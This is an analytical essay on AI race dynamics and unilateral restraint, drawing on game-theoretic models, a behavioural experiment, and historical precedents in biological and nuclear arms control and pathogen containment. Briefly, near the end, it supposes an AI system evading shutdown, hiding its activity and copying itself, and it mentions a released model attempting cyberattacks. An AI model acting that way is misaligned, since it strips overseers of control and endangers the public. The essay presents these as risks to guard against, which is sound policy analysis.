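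*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a well-known forerunner by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, teams in that model skimp on safety under competitive pressure and when they know too much about a rival's progress. In the 2016 model, the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues removed that limit and made each state choose between only two policies. These changes produced the Trust and Subversion situations.

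### Whether the prize is worth having

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating even on its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner and others predict, those countries have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the work is finished. If security is poor, they could instead steal the research and keep pace, but better security would make an attack more likely.

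Other researchers also connect racing with war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies. The side losing the race often used military action to keep the winner from deploying its system. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the game is partly meant to raise awareness of AI risks and players risk nothing by starting a war. But it does show that people who think the scenario through readily consider an attack.

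Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, and methods of control are least likely to keep up with a sudden leap. And if the United States won with its system under control, the few people who ran that system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and other Americans. They could use it to stage a coup, even if the race had been meant to defend democracy.

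These are good reasons to want a joint halt but weaker reasons for one state to stop alone, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. In it, an American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it will build, though it would refrain if it put China's chance at 5%. Its decision depends as much on what the rival will choose, which is the second premise of the futility argument, as on the danger of the technology.

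Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by changing the prisoner's dilemma in two steps. They first lower the value of a race by both sides from 2 to 1, because racing increases the risks of escaped AI, misuse, preventive war, nuclear instability and a gradual surrender of decisions to machines. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. Racing against a state that has stopped is now worth 3, the same as stopping too.

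They ask readers to give little weight to anything about the numbers except their order, but their conclusion depends on a tie, so the slightest extra benefit from racing alone would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic because restraint by one side makes the other less afraid and so less likely to race. In July 2025 they added that no race to AGI had begun, which is harder to maintain after the speeches American leaders made in September 2026.

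The best argument against racing is that it leaves less time to study each generation of models. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next, more dangerous one arrives. Supporters of racing answer that stronger models teach researchers more about the dangers and can help with the research. But a slower developer eventually gets the same models and has longer to study each one.

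### How people behave in a simulated race

Real people don't always play as game theory recommends. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing one competitor. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

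The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had taken risks might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

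From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. A player's general taste for gambling did not predict unsafe choices either.

The competitor's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had chosen it in the round before. The evidence for the finding in the title, about falling behind, is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis controls for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were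 ahead took slightly more risks. The results about the competitor's previous move and about falling behind both came from exploring the data after the main predictions had failed.

The rules also encouraged risk. A player needed only one more unsafe choice than the competitor to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, a single unsafe choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum chance was 90%. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an out-of-control AI system would hurt everyone.

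If governments and companies do match each other's risks, restraint by a leader might make its rival more careful. But if they also become reckless when they fall behind, Amodei's plan to slow down while widening the American lead would keep Chinese laboratories behind and tempt them to cut corners. These are only possibilities, because the evidence comes from an experiment with prizes of £2.

### How bad a Chinese lead would be

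The strongest argument for racing concerns who would hold power. China's government imprisons its critics, has detained Uyghurs en masse in Xinjiang, has crushed the opposition in Hong Kong, and refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, and AI that did those jobs would not refuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual fear as an authoritarian state achieving lasting world domination, ending free elections and making total control of the population permanent. A defeat that no later generation could undo would be far worse than losing an ordinary arms race, and a person could reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe to prevent it.

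How much risk of extinction a state should accept in a race depends on how extinction compares with losing to a rival. Before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion might destroy the Earth's atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Few governments would go that far, but people can at least in principle recover from conquest, unlike extinction.

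One objection is that the race has no finish line, although American politicians speak of winning AI as though it had one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the dangers would continue after somebody had built the first AGI, since a later and stronger system might escape even if the first did not. Two recent RAND publications also move away from the idea of a sprint. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience and risk management. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over either winning the race or slowing it.

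A state could still win the race if AI improved itself so quickly that rivals could never close a lead of a few months. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2024, but people still direct the work there.

A lead probably would not give lasting dominance either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Followers can copy or steal the leader's advances or sabotage its data centres, and nuclear weapons would still deter attack unless AI provided a way round them. Military strength also requires large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. China currently lags seven or eight months behind released American models, and this has plainly not given America dominance over it.

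This reply weakens the hope of an American victory as much as the fear of a Chinese one. If a few months' lead is decisive, losing it is terrible, but the other side then has a strong reason to attack first. If it is not decisive, the United States could survive a period in second place. Supporters of racing sometimes assume that an American lead would keep the peace while a Chinese lead would end freedom for good, but they then need to explain why only one of the two leads would last.

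Another reply is that an uncontrolled system harms its builder too, so Chinese leaders have their own reason for caution. But understanding the danger doesn't always stop people from building such a system, since the American companies building AI fastest are also the ones whose staff worry most about losing control of it.

Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the danger. For deliberate misuse, it is largely true from an American or Taiwanese point of view, because it matters who gives the orders. For loss of control, it depends on which country would be more careful, and the evidence is mixed. The most alarming known incident involved American AI agents, but the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 although its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If the United States stopped, Chinese laboratories would have no leader to chase and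 could spend longer on safety. But they might not, and a government that expected the Americans to resume might hurry to get ahead during the pause.

After running their game for almost four years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had grown more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. This is the opinion of a few people who watched players improvise, but it fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which both sides have less reason to race when the loser keeps more. However, the agreement would be made before the race, and the winner would then be too strong for anyone to enforce it.

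### What the models leave out

Governments act on their beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs may differ. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, *C* has a single value that both states know. Suppose instead that the leader puts it at 1 and the follower at 4, with a gap of 0.2, and that each knows the other's view. Each will then pause only if it expects the other to. If the beliefs are reversed, the leader pauses and the follower races. A president who considers the danger a hoax in effect sets *C* at zero, and arguments about payoffs will not persuade him to pause until he takes the danger seriously, as Trump may have begun to do. Roussel and colleagues note that public and expert concern has been growing since 2023, which by itself would make a pause more attractive to both sides.

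Leaders and companies can also have interests that differ from their country's. American presidents face an election every four years, and a company can gain from a race that harms the country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that elections in their game disrupted long-term American strategy, and that companies stressed safety to governments while often giving it less priority internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another if China had no AI industry. An American law could stop that part of the race without any foreign government's consent.

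A two-player model is a fair approximation for states, since Russia and North Korea cannot currently train frontier models. Every additional player makes trust harder. In the version of the trust dilemma where falling behind has a payoff of −20, a state must be at least 72% sure that nobody else is racing for stopping to be in its interest. One rival that is 90% likely to keep its word meets that threshold. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all four keep their word is 66%, which is below it.

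The models also end the race once somebody builds the system. In reality the loser may carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own, which a careful winner would still have to prevent. If the winner could not, coming first would be worth less than in any of these tables.

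## Past cases in which one state stopped and a rival went on

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then built a huge secret programme to make them. People who think it pointless for one country to stop AI alone can cite this as evidence that rivals cheat, while those who favour stopping can reply that giving up the weapons did the United States no harm. Both are largely right about the facts. With nuclear weapons, a rival sometimes matched the other side's restraint and sometimes took advantage of it.

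### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive measures such as immunisation. He did not make this conditional on Soviet actions, and U.S. State Department historians call it a "unilateral decision".

Nixon's main public reason for renouncing biological weapons resembles the fear of losing control of AI. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents), he said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and may cause global epidemics.

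*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, adds more practical reasons. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme, which the Vietnam War had made unpopular. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies that found the weapons risky and of little military use. Meselson also argued that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon that much weaker countries could copy. Nixon saw little need for biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

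The renunciation was incomplete. Nixon's order still allowed research on offensive uses where defence required it. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had also broken the ban by keeping a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and Nixon endorsed its aims. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. It then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Nobody can prove that Nixon's decision changed Soviet minds, but the United States could hardly have promoted a ban while making the weapons itself.

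The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and 189 states now belong to it. But it has no binding verification system, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) points out. Members are supposed to send each other annual declarations about their biological work, but many don't.

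In July 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring. George W. Bush's government doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and worried about business secrets and its own defensive research. The members are still discussing verification. After their August 2026 meeting, they had five days of negotiation left to finish proposals for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

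### The Soviet programme

At about the time Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet government decided to expand its work on them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a large new programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to an army than natural strains. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

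Nixon promised that giving up biological weapons would not leave the United States open to surprise, because American intelligence agencies would watch what other countries did. The agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but for almost 20 years they failed to grasp how big it was. A government that stops AI development and relies on its spies to warn it of a rival's progress could make the same mistake.

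Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists and others. They concluded that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they falsely believed that the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). This casts doubt on the idea that American restraint gave the Soviet Union its opening.

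The United States had encouraged that belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Later news of the CIA's stockpile can only have strengthened Soviet suspicions.

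The Soviet Union was therefore partly competing with an opponent that had already stopped. This weakens the case as evidence of how a rival responds to restraint, since Soviet officials did not believe the other side had stopped. The case also suggests that a country that stops AI research would have to let its rivals see that it had stopped. Laboratories that already keep their best models secret would find that difficult.

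Suspicion does not excuse Soviet leaders, who signed a treaty and then broke it on a huge scale. Kremlin documents published by Hoffman (2010) show them debating how to conceal the programme in the last years of the Cold War, while rebuffing American and British protests.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American and Soviet governments argued about the cause throughout the 1980s.

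Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, later investigated the outbreak with colleagues. They reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had been blowing from the north shortly before the outbreak. According to Dawn, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the city's Communist Party chief in 1979, had by then admitted as Russia's president that the anthrax came from the laboratory.

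The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, supports in one respect the claim that stopping alone is futile, because American restraint did not prevent it. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local. A contagious germ could have reached the United States whether or not the Americans had their own programme. But Nixon had closed the American programme, and a second large programme would have created more opportunities for such accidents.

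There was still some danger at home. In 2001, anthrax sent through the American mail killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory.

Sverdlovsk also suggests that a rival's fear of harming itself may not make it careful. The Soviet government kept the programme going for at least another decade after the accident killed dozens of its own citizens. Chinese or American leaders might likewise continue after a serious AI accident.

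### Russia and North Korea today

The U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia and North Korea, both members of the Biological Weapons Convention, are violating it. According to the department, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and can produce and use biological weapons. As evidence, it cites the renovation of a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. It also assesses that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and still runs an offensive programme. North Korea joined the convention in 1987 and has submitted one declaration, in 1990, stating that it had nothing to report.

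The State Department is less definite about China. It says Chinese military institutions research toxins that could have military uses, and that it cannot tell whether China destroyed the weapons programme it had until at least the late 1980s.

These are one government's judgments, and much of the evidence is secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious, writing only that Russia might have kept parts of an offensive programme. Russia makes similar accusations. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of its Security Council, said that the United States and its allies were breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world, but he offered no documents as proof. The convention has no inspectors who could settle either side's claims.

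Outsiders also struggle to tell from an accident whether a laboratory is making weapons. In autumn 2026 a worker at a plague research institute in Siberia died of pneumonia. Russian officials said tests had found no link to the germs she worked with, but they quarantined more than 200 people without explaining why, according to Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears*. Outlook India's *Why a Suspected Plague Case at Russia's Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute* notes that even a confirmed laboratory infection would not prove that the institute was making weapons.

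### Did the United States lose by stopping?

For about 20 years the Soviet Union had biological weapons that the United States lacked, and there is no good evidence that it gained anything from them. It did not use them against the West, and it could not openly threaten to use weapons it denied having. It also spent heavily on them while its economy was failing. This case counts against the claim that a state puts itself at a disadvantage by stopping while a rival continues. However, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a deliberate attack, and it was perhaps also lucky, since they could not protect it from an accidental epidemic.

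This case gives more support to the claim that stopping is futile while a rival continues. The American decision to give up biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme and may not even have slowed it. But it ended one of the two largest programmes and helped to produce a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The State Department accuses only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes today, though it has concerns about China and Iran. Many other countries could make biological weapons and apparently do not. Some of them would have gone without them anyway, because the weapons are hard to use in war and widely detested.

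The lesson that rivals cheat is the better supported of the two, but it comes from an agreement that gave nobody the right to inspect, so it is weaker evidence about agreements with inspections. The United States, Britain and Russia took a first step towards inspections in September 1992, when they agreed to let one another visit non-military biological sites. Visits took place in 1993 and 1994, but the arrangement collapsed over access to military facilities.

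### Stopping nuclear tests

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing until the end of October, and the Soviet Union resumed before they stopped. From early November, all three refrained from testing while they negotiated a treaty. They had no formal agreement or inspections.

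The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at around 50 megatons. It must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating.

The Soviet Union's resumption of nuclear testing in September 1961 is an example of breakout, a secret advance by a party that has agreed to stop. The United States tested underground two weeks later but needed until April 1962 to resume large tests in the atmosphere. President John F. Kennedy explained that a country could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. An AI company that halted would have the same difficulty keeping its researchers. The American disadvantage soon passed,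 however, and in 1962 the United States carried out more tests than in any other year.

In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

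According to an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. It did not slow the development of weapons much. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A limit on AI that covered only large data centres might likewise move the work to places or methods that are harder to detect. The article adds that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

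In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan refused, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The pause failed to end American testing, but no one has identified a lasting advantage that it gave the United States. During the pause, Soviet officials also let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which was a step towards checking compliance with a ban on underground tests.

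The major powers stopped all nuclear explosions in the 1990s, and the 1996 test ban treaty helped make that a norm, although it has never come into force. The Arms Control Association argues that a verifiable ban directly limits every party's ability to develop more advanced weapons. But the US State Department says Russia has secretly carried out very small nuclear tests since 1996, though the department found no new problems in 2024.

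### The cuts of 1991

The best example of unilateral restraint that worked is the American cut in tactical nuclear weapons, small warheads meant for use on the battlefield, in 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried about who would end up with thousands of Soviet tactical warheads. A treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a Soviet promise, that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked Gorbachev to do the same.

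Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin continued them after the Soviet Union broke up. Together the two countries withdrew many thousands of warheads within a few years.

The danger fell, and the United States lost little, since it kept thousands of long-range warheads. But there was no system for verifying the cuts, and American officials came to believe that Russia had not kept all its promises. They have since estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, against about 200 American ones. Conditions in 1991 were also unusually favourable. The Soviet government was short of money, wanted better relations with the West and shared the American fear of losing warheads. China's government in 2026 shares some of the fear, but has little of the Soviet government's need for money or wish for better relations with the West.

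### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Bush's cuts included the American nuclear weapons in South Korea, which had given up a secret nuclear programme in the 1970s under American pressure. North Korea at first responded by agreeing with the South to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons, and in 1992 it let in international inspectors. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

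International inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but in 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

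North Korea continued its nuclear weapons program after South Korea stopped its own, and the danger grew. South Korea has remained secure and become far richer than the North, but it relies on an American promise to defend it. The Washington Free Beacon reports that an overwhelming majority of South Koreans now want their country to have nuclear weapons.

In the 1990s Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, partly in return for Russian, American and British assurances about its borders. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so they might not have protected it. But it had no powerful ally bound to fight for it, and of these cases, its experience best supports the claim that stopping puts a state at a disadvantage.

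### Did treaties restrain only the willing?

Critics say countries keep arms control agreements only when they never wanted to break them. By 1985 the American government had accused the Soviet Union of nine arms control violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The Washington Free Beacon makes the same criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that American allies refrained from building nuclear weapons because the United States protected them, while North Korea and Pakistan built them regardless. By its count, four countries have joined the original five nuclear powers since the treaty took effect in 1970. That slightly overstates the failure, because Israel probably had a bomb by 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, so North Korea is the only one of the four that joined it and then built a bomb.

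Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually reply that many more countries could have acquired nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. There are now nine, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025). American protection explains much of this, as critics say, but it does not explain why Sweden and Switzerland, which had no American guarantee, gave up their nuclear plans. The treaty also helped persuade countries to forgo the bomb, because doing so was safer if inspectors were checking their neighbours. Inspectors were the first to catch North Korea breaking the treaty.

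The system is now under strain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Front and Center*, 2026). A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed that year (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

Limiting how many countries have the technology would help less with AI than with nuclear weapons if the danger were loss of control. Nine countries can have nuclear weapons for decades without disaster, but a single uncontrollable AI system might cause one. However, a halt would at first have to bind only the United States and China, the two countries that can now train frontier models.

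### How AI differs

The biological weapons that Nixon gave up earned no money, and his own advisers thought them nearly useless in war. Frontier AI models earn large revenues, and the same model that helps a hacker also helps doctors and engineers. A government that stopped developing them would therefore meet more resistance at home than Nixon did, and its rival would have more reason to continue than the Soviet Union had.

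AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hide, but anyone with enough chips can run a stolen or published model. Training a new frontier model is more like making a bomb, because it depends on advanced chips, which are scarce.

In 1969 and 1991, the United States already had another weapon that could deter an attack. If it stopped AI development, it would still have its nuclear weapons and its existing AI models. These might deter a Chinese government with better AI, but not an AI system that had escaped its makers' control.

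The nuclear cases provide little evidence about loss of control, because a nuclear warhead stays where its owners put it. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a germ can escape and, if it is contagious, spread far beyond the country that made it. Unlike a germ, though, an AI system could plan to avoid being shut down. It could hide what it was doing, copy itself and look for help, and the government that built it might not know that it had lost control.

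## How research on dangerous pathogens is contained

Although dangerous pathogens can escape and spread, governments have seldom ended research on them. They allow most of it under containment, which means that only approved people may do it, in approved places and with safeguards matched to the hazard. Supporters of containing AI research want to copy this system. Some of its rules are laws, some are conditions of funding and some are only advice. Scientists or governments have also paused or banned particular experiments when they doubted that the safeguards were good enough.

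### From risk assessment to biosafety level

A laboratory first considers how dangerous the germ is. The World Health Organization (WHO) and American health agencies sort germs into four risk groups, according to how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Germs in group 1 do not make healthy adults ill. Those in group 4, such as Marburg virus, often kill, threaten the wider community and usually have no treatment.

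The laboratory then considers the work it plans to do. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, stress that the risk group does not by itself determine the precautions. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, the same organism may need different precautions depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. For example, testing a drop of a patient's blood for a germ is less dangerous than growing litres of it.

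The assessment ends in one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds to the one below:

| Level | Typical germs | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Staff work on an open bench, wash their hands and do not eat in the room |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Only trained staff enter during work. They use a cabinet with filtered airflow for anything that splashes or sprays, and sterilise the waste |
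| 3 | Tuberculosis, SARS | Two sets of self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the building, and air flows inwards. Staff handle the germ only inside cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola, Marburg | The laboratory is isolated. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach into closed cabinets through fixed gloves. Filters clean the outgoing air, and the laboratory sterilises its liquid waste |

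The United States describes these levels in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the CDC, the national public health agency. The CDC calls the manual advisory and says no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. Laboratories follow it largely because funders and inspectors expect them to.

### Licences, staff checks and incident reports

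American law is stricter for about 60 germs and toxins known as select agents, which include Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Congress began to regulate transfers of them in 1996, after a man bought plague bacteria by post under false pretences. It extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001, and holding a select agent without registration is now a crime.

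The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses the laboratories. An applicant must name a responsible official, submit plans for safety, security and emergencies, and pass an inspection. Registration lasts at most three years, and inspectors may also arrive unannounced.

The FBI checks everyone who would have access to these pathogens. The law excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that 10,639 people had approval in 2010. Such checks cannot exclude everyone dangerous. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at an army laboratory. For the most dangerous pathogens, employers must now also judge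 whether each person is reliable, both before and after granting access.

A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release of a select agent immediately and send a written account within seven days. The public mainly sees annual totals of these reports.

A fixed list has a weakness, because a scientist can take a pathogen that is not on it and make it more dangerous. Most of the political argument has been about this kind of work, called gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or cause more harm.

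### Pauses alongside containment

The modern system grew partly out of a moratorium. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about bacteria that might carry new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but academic scientists could see what their colleagues published, and Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere had complied.

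The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines the next year. In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace the guidelines with a wider policy on all biohazards.

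A second voluntary pause began in January 2012, after Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. About 40 leading influenza researchers, including Hualan Chen, who ran a major Chinese laboratory in Harbin, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the American government published new rules on risky research a month after the pause ended.

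The third pause began in October 2014, when the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air. It followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new panel was ready to review such proposals. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports critics' complaint that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also says that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause. NIH officials maintained that this work fell outside the official definition. The pause could restrict only work that met the definition, and the agency that funded the work also decided what met it.

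### The American ban of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of any of these outcomes:

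- making a germ more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- helping it to resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated germ.

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror organism from spreading. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making one, warned against doing so in the journal Science. Other scientists consider a ban premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report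 from Science.

Work that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but without a substantial risk of doing so, counts as "potential" dangerous research. An agency may fund it only after a new independent body has reviewed it and found that it does not meet the definition of the banned kind. The body's members include biologists, security specialists, ethicists and police, and it must publish their names. It should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Under the earlier rules, the agencies that wanted to fund the work did much of the judging.

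Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their current federal grants and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), they may also face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from those who obtain money through false statements.

The policy also stops American funding for any life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China. In other countries, the agency must check that the laboratory meets American standards.

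These rules apply only to federal funding. A company that takes none can still legally do many of the prohibited experiments if it obeys the select agent rules and other laws. The policy acknowledges that stopping them all would require new legislation. It also exempts purely computational work, such as designing a virus without making it, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

The United States adopted this ban without waiting for China or Russia to accept a similar one, although a virus made in either country could reach America. The policy states that such research should not take place anywhere "in any circumstance", but the health department has only encouraged other countries to follow, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Trump refuses to slow AI development while China advances, but he did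 not apply the same reasoning to this research.

In October 2026 China's government published a draft ban on exporting certain techniques for modifying pathogens, including some gain-of-function methods, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). This measure is narrower than the American ban. It would keep the techniques from foreigners but would not stop anyone from using them in China, so it is poor evidence that China is following the United States.

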